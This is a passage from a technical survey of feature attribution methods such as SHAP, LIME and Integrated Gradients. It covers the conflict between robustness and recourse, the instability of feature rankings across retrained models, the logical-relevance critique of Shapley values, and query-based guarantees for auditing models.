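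They define useful advice generously. A user at x can move by at most some distance δ, possibly with restrictions, such as not being able to change their age. The user is satisfied if the move achieves a stated goal, such as acceptance by a classifier or a rise of a certain size in a credit score. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input y achieves the goal, the attribution at x points towards such a y:

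a(x) = α × (y − x), for some α > 0

Recourse sensitivity allows an attribution of any length that points in a successful direction, and any attribution at all if the user can't reach the goal. It is easy to achieve alone by searching for the nearest successful input, as is robustness by returning the same attribution for everyone.

Their running example is a website that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let d be the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person, where black is 0 and white is 1. The website accepts a photo if d² is at least 0.09, so the background must be at least 0.3 lighter or darker than the person.

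Suppose the user can change d by at most 0.4. At d = −0.2, darkening the background slightly is enough, while lightening it would require raising d by 0.5, which exceeds the limit. The attribution must therefore be negative. By symmetry, it must be positive at d = 0.2. Between these two points, every photo can pass with an allowed change, so the attribution can never be zero. But a continuous function that goes from negative to positive must be zero somewhere, so no robust attribution is recourse sensitive here.

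Fokkema and colleagues use f = x² to sketch the same proof, and for a single feature they work out exactly when the two properties can coexist. One must be able to split the inputs where recourse is possible into a group that the method tells to go down and a group that it tells to go up, with the advice right for everyone and the two groups nowhere touching. Whether this is possible depends on how far the user can move as well as on the model:

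| Largest change in d | Rejected photos that darkening can fix | Rejected photos that lightening can fix | Can an attribution be robust and recourse sensitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | d ≤ −0.1 | d ≥ 0.1 | Yes, by passing through zero where nothing helps |
| 0.4 | d ≤ 0.1 | d ≥ −0.1 | No |
| 0.6 | All | All | Yes, by always recommending a lighter background |

The conflict occurs when the user can move at least 0.3, half the width of the rejected range, but less than 0.6, the full width. The general theorem holds for any reach δ because the model can vary. Fokkema and colleagues construct a valley of the right width for each δ, and in models with many features they place it along one direction.

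They expect most non-trivial models in practice to have such places, since even a linear model with one added quadratic feature can have them. This seems likely, although they do not measure how many users would be near one. This limit differs from the theorem about guessing, which concerned what a user can infer from a complete and linear attribution. At these places, even a method with full information about the model has no good number to return.

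### How the popular methods fail

Every attribution method must fail to be continuous or fail to provide recourse on some model. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are continuous in the two examples that Fokkema and colleagues work out analytically, so they must fail to provide recourse there.

For f = x², SmoothGrad returns 2x because the added noise averages out. At x = 0 the attribution is zero, although a user could raise the output with a large enough step in either direction. The sign is right at every other input. The failure at x = 0 matters mainly because the attributions at nearby inputs are tiny, so a user could easily conclude that changing the feature has little effect.

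Integrated Gradients fails on a much larger set. For f(x) = exp(−x²), with the baseline at the peak, x = 0, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at the peak. A user at x > δ who wants a lower output has to move further right, but the attribution points left, so it fails every such user.

Most of this failure comes from how the definition uses the attribution's sign. Dividing the attribution by the distance from the baseline gives the average slope between the baseline and x, which is negative to the right of the peak and positive to the left. Moving against that slope lowers the output on both sides. But the average slope shrinks to zero at the peak, which leaves the same gap as SmoothGrad. The theorem explains only this gap, and the larger failure comes from completeness.

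Fokkema and colleagues ran the standard LIME and SHAP software on 53 greyscale profile pictures made from a single icon, using a classifier that compared the contrast with a threshold. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME gave correct directions. For another, each method gave every pixel the same value, which was large and positive for LIME with hand-drawn segments, tiny and negative for SHAP, and zero for the rest. Lightening the person and the background equally doesn't change the contrast, so the user could not learn from any of these maps how to get the picture accepted.

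This is only an illustration, using toy pictures and a one-line classifier. The appendix also drops a factor from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which makes it seem to agree with the gradient up to scale. The correct formula multiplies by each pixel's brightness, but it still returns zero for the flat picture. The flat map isn't an accident, though, because the gradient is zero only when the person and the background are equally bright on average. That user has the most options, because making the background either lighter or darker would help.

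Methods that search for a nearby successful input can instead give unstable advice. Suppose a classifier rejects every point inside a circle and accepts the rest. The nearest accepted point lies straight outwards, so a tiny step across the centre can reverse the advice. No choice of direction at the centre makes the advice continuous.

### Ways around the conflict

Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness before recourse, since recourse is the purpose of the explanation. That seems right for the photos. A user at d = −0.01 who is told to make the background darker and another at d = 0.01 who is told to make it lighter might be puzzled if they compared their advice, but both would get their pictures accepted.

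They warn that the jumps can affect many users even though a randomly chosen input almost never lands on one. In a classification task, the jumps occur at points that have more than one nearest accepted input, and these points are sparse. But everyone close to such a point has a neighbour who gets very different advice, and in extreme cases that could be every user.

A model avoids the problem if its accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. Each rejected input then has exactly one nearest accepted input, and the change needed to reach it varies continuously with the rejected input. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this change is both robust and recourse sensitive. In their view, only very simple classifiers qualify. The loan model does, because its output is a concave function of the three features. For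 the applicant who needs 0.55, the nearest accepted point has about 4.99 less debt and a credit score a quarter of a point higher, and similar applicants get similar advice. Accepted photos do not form a convex set, because they fall into two separate groups.

Another option is to change the features. If the website explains that the photo needs more contrast, the user doesn't need to know in which direction to move d, because the classifier depends on contrast in the same way for every photo. This works when someone can find such a feature and the user knows how to change it.

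The most general proposal is to return a set of answers. A photo at d = −0.2 would get "darker", one at d = 0 would get "darker or lighter" and one at d = 0.2 would get "lighter". Fokkema and colleagues offer this as a preliminary thought, without a theorem, and suggest that notions of continuity for sets could replace ordinary continuity.

In the photo example the set would still change abruptly, because lightening first becomes possible at d = −0.1 and adds a second option. Hemi-continuity, one notion of continuity for sets, has two halves. As the input moves away from a point, one half forbids options from suddenly appearing and the other forbids them from vanishing. The set in this example satisfies the first half but not the second. However, the advice never reverses, because "darker" remains valid when "lighter" joins it. This is probably the part of robustness that matters to someone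 comparing their explanation with a neighbour's.

### Rankings that change with retraining

In the last of these conflicts, the input stays fixed and the model changes. Suppose two features are almost copies of each other in the training data. A model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second will predict equally well, and random choices in training may decide which one the lender gets. Marginal SHAP would rank a different feature as the most important for each model.

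Caraker and colleagues turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. Their preprint, dated May 2026, defines three properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a larger attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: for every two features, the ranking puts one above the other.

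This is not the completeness axiom. The proof assumes that j and k are correlated features for which training can produce two models, f and f′, that order them oppositely. It takes four steps:

1. By completeness, the ranking puts one of the two features on top, say j.
2. By stability, it also puts j above k for f′.
3. But f′ gives k the larger attribution, so faithfulness requires k above j.
4. The ranking cannot do both. If it had put k on top, the same contradiction would arise with f.

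The proof does not need completeness. Faithfulness to f requires ranking j above k, and faithfulness to f′ requires ranking k above j. No stable ranking can do both, even if it leaves some pairs undecided. A tie also fails, because it does not put j above k as f does. Ties would satisfy faithfulness only if it were weakened to require that the ranking not contradict a model. The theorem still holds with this weaker condition, but only if completeness is assumed. Caraker and colleagues verified their proofs in Lean, a program that checks each logical step. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions express the intended trade-off.

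The preprint does not appear to have been peer reviewed, and it misstates the result of Bilodeau and colleagues as a conflict between axioms. The core theorem is simple enough for readers to check without relying on Lean or a referee, but the empirical claims require more caution.

### How often rankings change

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. If two features carry nearly the same information, the one that the first tree happens to use removes most of the signal, so the later trees have little reason to use the other. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula in which the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.26 times at ρ = 0.9. In their simulations, the trees used the favoured feature only about 2 times as often as the other when each tree had a single split, and 1.3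 times as often at depth 3, so the formula predicts the size of the gap poorly. Random forests train their trees independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows, but the order of two nearly equal features can still change from one run to the next.

A clear real-world example comes from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Across 50 boosted models, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area", whose correlation is 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected if their order were random. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one was clearly more important than the other. Correlation therefore makes a ranking unstable only when the features also matter about equally.

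In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues report unstable attributions in 68%. They consider this figure conservative because the survey had limited power to detect instability. But it may be too high if the survey used the same procedure as their experiments, in which each new model generally also got a new split of the data into training and test sets. The SHAP values therefore changed partly because the test cases did. On the breast cancer data, keeping the test set fixed reduced the share of unstable feature pairs from 37% to 23%. The 68% figure also counts datasets, so it doesn't show how many pairs were unstable in each, or whether their order mattered.

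For neural networks, 87% of the pairs on the breast cancer data were unstable. The sampling in Kernel SHAP could produce such changes by itself, so they also kept a single network and recomputed the values with different reference samples. Only 11% of pairs were then unstable, and only 4% with a larger sample, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

### Averaging over models

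Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which trains many models with different random seeds, averages each feature's SHAP values across them and reports a tie where features are indistinguishable. Averages are almost never exactly equal, so in practice a statistical test declares a tie when the average difference between two features' attributions, divided by its standard error, is below 1.96. A tie may therefore mean only that the developer trained too few models to detect a difference. DASH also needs the training data and code, which a loan applicant, unlike the lender, does not have.

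Averaging models makes feature rankings steadier. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the rate at which pairs of features swapped places fell from 18.7% for single models to 3.7% for averages of 25 models. That is still higher than the rate given in the preprint's summary, which is below 1% for 25 models.

The breast cancer result is less convincing. For the perimeter and area features, the swap rate was 29.8% with 25 models and fell to zero with 50. But the experiment had only 50 models, and any two averages over all 50 would be identical, so the zero rate is probably automatic. The preprint's formula implies that this pair needs about 120 models for a swap rate of 5%.

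Switching to conditional SHAP gives exact copies of a feature equal credit, but Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to features that are only correlated and have equal causal effects.

Other researchers had already studied explanations that differ between equally good models. A Rashomon set is the collection of models whose error is within a small margin of the best. *Can we Agree?* (2023) describes models in such a set that make similar predictions for the same input but rank the features differently. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) notes that finding the whole set is tractable only for linear models with squared error, so researchers usually train many models and keep the good ones. Caraker and colleagues credit that paper with observing that rankings across such a set are inherently partial, which their theorem formalises.

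*Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) reports that using a set of models can bring attributions closer to the "ground truth" than using one. This is plausible if "ground truth" means how the features relate to the outcome in the data, because the quirks of individual models tend to average out. The finding doesn't extend to explaining what a particular model does. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining one model from explaining a class of models. For debugging a single model, they recommend reporting that model's SHAP values with a warning.

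The same applies to a rejected applicant, since the decision came from one model. If the lender's model uses only the first of two nearly identical features, attributions averaged over 25 other models will show the two as tied. The applicant might then try to improve the second feature, which would not change the lender's model's output.

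## Shapley values against logical relevance

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which features the rejection depended on. Logic gives an exact answer, and Shapley values can contradict it even when they are computed without error for a single fixed model. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) conclude in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values are the wrong foundation for explaining predictions.

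### Sufficient sets and relevant features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

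The loan applicant's output of 0.50 is below the 0.55 needed for approval. Suppose credit scores run from 300 to 850. Fixing the score and the debt guarantees rejection, because no income can raise the output above 0.50. If the score can vary, a score of 850 raises the output to 0.575, and if the debt can vary, paying it off raises the output to 0.70. The credit score and the debt therefore form the only minimal sufficient set, so income is irrelevant. Yet income's attribution against the typical applicant was +0.10, twice the credit score's.

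Equivalently, a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that could alter the prediction if they changed while the others stayed fixed. This applicant has two such sets, the debt alone and the credit score alone.

When a model outputs a number instead of a decision, a definition of sufficiency must specify how large a change in the output matters. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if fixing their values keeps the output similar to its current value with probability 1.

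### Four ways to disagree

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the 2023 paper in which Huang and Marques-Silva first made the objection, lists four possible failures of exact Shapley values:

- An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score.
- An irrelevant feature has a larger score, in absolute value, than a relevant one.
- A relevant feature has a score of zero.
- At the same input, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one has a score of zero.

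These papers define the payoff of a set of features as the average output over all inputs that agree with x on that set, with every combination of values equally likely. This makes the features independent, so the marginal and conditional games are the same and the dispute over which to use doesn't matter here.

All four failures occur together in a regression tree with two features, from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −½ when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1):

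| Features fixed | Possible outputs | Sufficient for an output of 1? | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −½, 3/2, 1, 1 | No | 3/4 |
| x₁ | 1, 1 | Yes | 1 |
| x₂ | 3/2, 1 | No | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}, so x₂ is irrelevant. The Shapley values come from the last column:

x₁: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 5/4) = 1/8 − 1/8 = 0

x₂: ½ × (5/4 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/4

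Changing x₁ to 0 would raise the output to 3/2, and changing x₂ to 0 would not affect it, but the Shapley values give all the credit to x₂. With a single baseline of (0, 0), x₂ still ranks higher, scoring 1 to x₁'s ½.

The result depends on the tolerance. Létoffé and colleagues set it at 0.5 for this tree, which is exactly the difference between 3/2 and 1. By their own definition, {x₂} would therefore also be sufficient, and x₂ would be relevant. Any smaller tolerance gives the result above.

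Similar failures occur with yes-or-no outputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* uses a function of three binary features whose output equals x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0.

| Input | Output | Minimal sufficient sets | Shapley values of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {x₁, x₂} | −1/4, −3/8, +1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃} | 0, 3/8, 1/8 |

At (1, 0, 1), the switch selects x₂, so x₃ is irrelevant, but it has a score of 1/8. At (1, 1, 1), x₁ is relevant but has a score of zero because its contributions cancel. Learning that the switch selects x₂ raises the average output from 3/4 to 1 if only x₂ is already known, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if only x₃ is already known. These two contributions have equal weights, and x₁'s other contributions are zero.

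Huang and Marques-Silva use this cancellation to build larger examples. They take any Boolean function, copy it using new features, and add a switch feature that selects one of the two copies. At an input where both copies have the same feature values, the switch's contributions cancel in pairs, so its score is zero. This gives a relevant feature a zero score for any odd number of features from three upwards. Other constructions give an irrelevant feature a non-zero score for any number of features from three upwards, and the largest score of any feature from four upwards.

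These failures also occur in continuous models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous model whose output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. At (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and ¼ for x₂, even though the output does not change with x₂ there. The output does rise with x₁, at a slope of 1 just below the input and 2 just above it, so a user who looked at the slopes would pick the right feature.

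### How common the failures are

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* checks all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables at all 16 inputs. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, repeat the check without the two constant functions and also count the cases in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score.

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 inputs |
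|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant feature with a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75 |
| Irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one | 61.72% | 10 |
| Relevant feature with a score of zero | 11.90% | 4 |
| Non-zero irrelevant feature and zero relevant feature together | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| Irrelevant feature ranked first | 1.90% | 0.2 |

The percentages of functions overstate how often a typical user would see a failure, because each function has 16 chances to fail. The last column divides the number of cases by the number of inputs, and one input can contain several cases.

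The 99.67% is also less alarming than it sounds. For x₁x₂ at (0, 1), x₁ = 0 fixes the output at 0, so x₂ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still 1/8, because fixing x₂ = 1 alone raises the average output from ¼ to ½. Almost any interaction produces a small score like this for an irrelevant feature, and it need not mislead anyone unless it outranks a relevant feature.

Most Boolean functions of four variables are also unlike the models developers train. The paper therefore tested circuits derived from decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets with six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and the rate was above half for three of the six datasets. No relevant feature had a score of zero. These benchmarks are artificial and follow logical rules, so the rates may not hold for lending or medical data.

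The proofs for larger numbers of features show that failures exist, but not that they are frequent. They guarantee that at least about 2^(2^(n−1)) functions of n variables have an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score, which is only the square root of the total number of functions. With four variables, this minimum is about 250 functions, whereas the enumeration found 65,320.

All these figures are for exact Shapley values. The SHAP software estimates these values, and on the six benchmarks its estimates ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs.

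### Why the dummy axiom survives

A non-zero score for an irrelevant feature does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom covers only features that never affect the model's output. In the switch function, x₃ is irrelevant at (1, 0, 1) but relevant at (1, 1, 1), and it decides the output whenever x₁ is 0, so it is not a dummy.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* makes the relation between irrelevance and the dummy axiom precise with a sufficiency function, which takes a set of fixed features and returns 1 if the set is sufficient and 0 otherwise. A feature is irrelevant at x exactly when fixing it never changes the output. An irrelevant feature is therefore a dummy of the sufficiency function at x, whereas the axiom concerns dummies of the model.

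A feature that the model ignores is irrelevant at every input. If the model uses a feature, then changing that feature alone alters the output at some input, and the feature is relevant there. The axiom and logical relevance therefore agree about the model as a whole but can disagree about a single prediction, which is what SHAP users usually ask about.

### Contribution to the difference from the average

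One can reply here, as to the theorem about guessing, that Shapley values were never meant to measure relevance, only to divide the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They do this correctly in all these examples. In the two-feature tree, learning that x₂ = 1 before learning x₁ raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and x₂'s Shapley value of 1/4 is half of that rise.

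This reply is right about what the numbers mean. It also exposes a weakness in the word "misleading". Létoffé and colleagues define it in both of their papers as a failure to match relevance, so every mismatch counts as misleading, whether or not any user draws a false conclusion.

A fairer test is whether the ranking misleads someone who wants to change the output. In the two-feature tree it does, because x₂ has the higher score but cannot change the output unless x₁ changes too. Someone who knew that the scores divide up the difference between the output and its average would know not to use them this way, but would still lack a ranking that works. The participants who read SHAP charts as advice about what to change needed such a ranking.

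The case against Shapley values is weaker for the main example in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The output is 1 when x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and changing any one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ makes it 1. Changing x₁ leaves the output at 0, so x₁ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is +0.172, the largest in absolute value, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ get −0.120 each.

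Marques-Silva and Huang reject the idea that the positive sign justifies the score, because x₁ plays no part in keeping the prediction at 0 or in changing it. But setting x₁ to 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8 and makes it possible to get an output of 1 by changing just one other feature. At (1, 0, 0, 0), a user would have to change x₁ as well. Someone who wants an output of 1 should therefore leave x₁ at 0, and the label "irrelevant" doesn't convey this.

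An irrelevant feature can even be worth changing. Suppose the rejected applicant earned 58 instead of 80, which gives an output of 0.49. Income is still irrelevant, because no raise is enough by itself and changing either of the other features can secure approval without one. But with a raise of 2, the applicant would have to pay off 5 of debt instead of 6 to be approved.

Proponents of Shapley values did invite the stronger reading. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which says that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. This is true in the dummy axiom's sense of "influence", but false if the word means influence on the prediction at hand.

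### Shapley values of the sufficiency game

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* proposed dropping Shapley values and scoring each feature by how often it appears in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight for small sets. By 2024, the group had traced the failures to the choice of game and kept Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* replaced the average output with the sufficiency function, which is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others.

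| Model and input | Scores with average outputs | Scores with sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature tree at (1, 1) | 0, 1/4 | 1, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 0, 1) | −1/4, −3/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Switch at (1, 1, 1) | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |

Létoffé and colleagues prove that these corrected scores are zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Fixing one more feature can make a set sufficient but never insufficient, so every contribution is 0 or 1 and contributions cannot cancel. A relevant feature contributes 1 when it is added to the other features of a minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature always contributes 0, because any sufficient set that contains it is still sufficient without it.

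The correction loses much of what made attributions attractive. The scores add up to 1 instead of f(x) minus the average, so they violate completeness in its usual sense. They are never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The rejected applicant would learn that debt and credit score count for ½ each, but not whether to borrow more or less.

These scores also give little information about small changes. Consider an approved applicant with an income of 80, a score of 700 and a debt of 10. A large enough change in any one feature would lead to rejection, so each gets 1/3, although income could fall by 30 without affecting the decision. With only one feature, that feature gets a score of 1 in every model whose output varies by more than the tolerance. The rising and falling models that had the same SHAP attribution therefore get the same score here too.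 The theorem about guessing doesn't apply to these scores, because they are not complete, but a user still can't use them to tell the two models apart.

The corrected scores can be hard to compute. If a score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant, computing it also determines whether the feature is relevant. That problem is NP-complete for one class of Boolean circuits (d-DNNF), so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Ordinary Shapley values for the same circuits can be computed exactly and efficiently.

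Létoffé and colleagues have tried two practical versions. One, from their 2024 paper, runs the standard SHAP software on a function that outputs 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes. On six small decision trees with several classes, the usual method ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 cases per tree, and the modified version never did. The modification can't help with the yes-or-no functions in the enumeration, because it leaves their scores unchanged or only reverses the signs.

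The newer tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders of the features. For complex models, it treats a set as sufficient if every sampled input that matches x on that set has the same prediction as x. The sample can be the training data, but with continuous features this has the same defect as the conditional game with exact matches. If nobody else in the data shares the applicant's exact income, debt or credit score, all three features score 1/3 regardless of the model.

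The 2026 paper compares the top five features under nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, measuring their overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports essentially no correlation, but the average overlap was zero on images of handwritten digits, about 0.7 on a small logical benchmark and 0.84 on the iris flower data. The two tools use different definitions, so disagreement is expected, and it doesn't show which one serves users better.

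### Reception

Reviewers have given the objection a mixed reception. Huang and Marques-Silva report that NeurIPS rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and they point to the public reviews. *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*. Other groups, including Biradar and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, have responded to the failures by proposing their own importance scores, some adapted from measures of voting power.

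Létoffé and colleagues also quote a defence of SHAP that acknowledges its limitations but appeals to its effectiveness and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and that researchers ought to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. That demand is reasonable where researchers inferred from a near-zero score that a feature made no difference, as the cancer-trial researchers did. It is much weaker where researchers used SHAP to suggest a hypothesis and then tested it by experiment.

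## Guarantees that remain

When SHAP suggests a hypothesis about a model, researchers can test it by changing the input and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this reliably detects spurious features if the model's output cannot change too quickly. Attributions keep some guarantees too, but only for restricted classes of models or when the user also learns something else about the model. (Averaging over M retrained models has a guarantee of its own, since Caraker and colleagues show that the variance falls in proportion to 1/M, but the average does not describe any one model.)

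### Running the model

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output depends on a feature when the feature rises by up to δ. The model is L-Lipschitz, so its output changes by at most L times the change in the feature. The hypotheses are the same as in the earlier test for spurious features, with ε as the smallest change that counts. The user runs the model at n random values of the feature in this range and concludes that the feature matters if any output differs from f(x).

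A model that is constant over the range never returns a different output, so the true negative rate is 1. If the output has moved by ε at some point, it cannot get back to its old value within a distance of ε/L. The output therefore differs from f(x) on a stretch up to 2ε/L long, and a random query lands there with probability 2ε/(Lδ). Theorem 5.1 of Bilodeau and colleagues accordingly gives

true positive rate = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

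With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries have a 92% chance. The same chances apply to the loan applicant's question about a raise of up to 10 thousand if the lender's output never changes by more than 0.005 per thousand of income, because Lδ is again 0.05.

The theorem needs two corrections. The main text describes a test that reports dependence only when an output exceeds ε, which would miss a model whose output moves by exactly ε. The proof in the appendix counts any movement. The proof also assumes that the whole stretch of length 2ε/L lies inside the range, but half of it is outside if the output moves by ε only at the end of the range. For example, a lender's output might stay flat until an income of 88 and then rise by 0.005 per thousand, reaching a gain of 0.01 at 90. The output differs from its flat value in only a fifth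 of the range, so five random queries detect the dependence with probability 67%. For every L-Lipschitz model, the detection probability is at least 1 − (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Evenly spaced queries do better than random ones. For the applicant, three queries at incomes of 81.7, 85 and 88.3 detect the dependence with certainty. Every income between 80 and 90 is within about 1.7 of one of them, and an output that has moved by 0.01 needs a distance of at least 2 to return to its original value.

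### Why many features are expensive

The appendix extends the formula to p features that change together by raising 2ε/(Lδ) to the power p, since a query must land in the right part of the range for every feature at once. For ten features, 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001, so a rate of 90% takes about 22,000 queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels. But if the output changes only in the corner where all ten features are near their maximum, the probability per query is 0.2¹⁰, and random sampling needs about 22 million queries.

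A grid with three values per feature has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points and detects every such model with certainty. No procedure can do much better. One can build 59,049 models that each differ from a constant only in a small bump, with no overlap between the bumps, and a query can reveal at most one of them. With 20,000 queries and no false alarms, the worst-case true positive rate is therefore at most 34%, however cleverly the user chooses the queries. (Theorem D.2 in the same appendix gives a lower limit of only about 920 queries, because its argument leaves out bumps at the edge of the range.)

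The number of queries grows exponentially because a model might respond only to one particular combination of values. The user can often avoid this growth by asking a narrower question. Testing ten features one at a time takes 30 queries, and finding out whether a hospital's watermark affects the output for one X-ray takes two, one with the watermark and one without.

The guarantee also depends on knowing L. For a neural network, one can get an upper bound on L by finding the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplying these factors, but the bound is usually far too high. If it is ten times too high, one feature needs 26 queries instead of three, and the grid for ten features grows to about 10¹⁴ points.

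Querying the model can also show which way to move a feature, if the effect isn't too small. Suppose the applicant's lender runs its model at K evenly spaced incomes in the 10 thousand above the present one and K in the 10 thousand below. The difference between the average outputs above and below is then within Lδ/(2K) of its true value, or 0.005 for K = 5. For the lender whose output rises by 0.0025 per thousand throughout, the true difference is 0.025, so ten queries are guaranteed to give the right direction. No fixed number of queries is enough for every model, because the formal definition of recourse also counts differences arbitrarily close to zero.

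Even with a known bound L on the model's slope, complete and linear attributions do not always show whether the model is rising or falling, because the rising and falling models that shared an attribution of zero had slopes no steeper than 1.

Explanations may still reduce the number of queries needed to audit a model. *XAudit* (2022) studies auditors who receive an explanation with each answer from the model. In the worst case, the reduction depends heavily on the class of models and the type of explanation. In the paper's experiments, every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries.

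An auditor who cannot choose the queries is in a weaker position. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who checks whether each person's explanation matches the model's outputs for other people in the same local region. The number of people the auditor needs depends mainly on how small the regions are, so more local explanations are harder to check from past decisions. For example, if a region contains one person in 10,000, the auditor needs records of about 100,000 people to find ten from that region.

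### Linear and additive models

Linear models are the simplest case, since a user can usually recover their coefficients from the attributions. An additive model replaces each linear term with a function of one feature, which can be curved. The marginal SHAP value of a feature is then exactly its function at the person's value minus that function's average over the baselines.

One attribution gives one point on the curve. The three lenders whose income attributions were identical at 80 look different once a user sees the attributions at other incomes:

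| Income term | At 60 | At 70 | At 80 | At 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 per thousand up to 60, then flat | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.0025 per thousand throughout | +0.05 | +0.075 | +0.10 | +0.125 |
| 0.005 per thousand up to 70, then falling at the same rate | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 | +0.05 |

In an additive model, the difference between two applicants' income attributions is the exact effect of moving from one income to the other. The applicant can therefore learn what a raise would do from the attributions of people who earn more, even if their scores and debts differ. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), by Bordt and von Luxburg, tests this with the standard Kernel SHAP software and finds that the estimated values for one feature lie almost exactly on the model's curve.

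The guarantee weakens gradually if the model is only close to additive. Suppose an additive model stays within η of the lender's model on every input, including the artificial ones that SHAP creates. Each SHAP value averages differences between two outputs, so it is within 2η of the additive model's value. An estimate of the effect of a raise, read off the SHAP curve, is then wrong by at most 6η, or 0.03 if η is 0.005. A good average fit would not be enough, because the fit might be poor for the applicant in question.

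The guarantee also depends on which output the developer explains, since a logistic regression is additive in its score but not in its probability.

Bordt and von Luxburg extend the result to interactions. They call a model additive of order n if it is a sum of functions that each use at most n features. Their Theorem 8 states that, for the marginal game, three kinds of interaction scores of order n recover such a model as a sum of this form. For order 2, the scores consist of one number per feature and one per pair. Three models earlier had the same Shapley values at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), and these scores tell them apart:

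| Model | Shapley values | Scores of x₁ and x₂ alone | Score of the pair | Output lost by removing x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | (½, ½) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (½, ½) | ½ and ½ | 0 | ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) | (½, ½) | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is the score of x₁ alone plus the score of the pair, so a user can now work out what removing x₁ would do. But a model with 30 features needs 465 scores instead of 30, and they describe the model exactly only if it has no interactions among three or more features.

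### No method is best in every neighbourhood

For other models, an attribution can only approximate, and the user has to decide where the approximation should be good. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original one. They differ in which altered inputs they use and in whether they match the model's outputs or its slopes:

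| Method | Altered inputs | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | Gaussian noise added | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
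| LIME | Random features set to zero, mostly few at a time | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Change in output |

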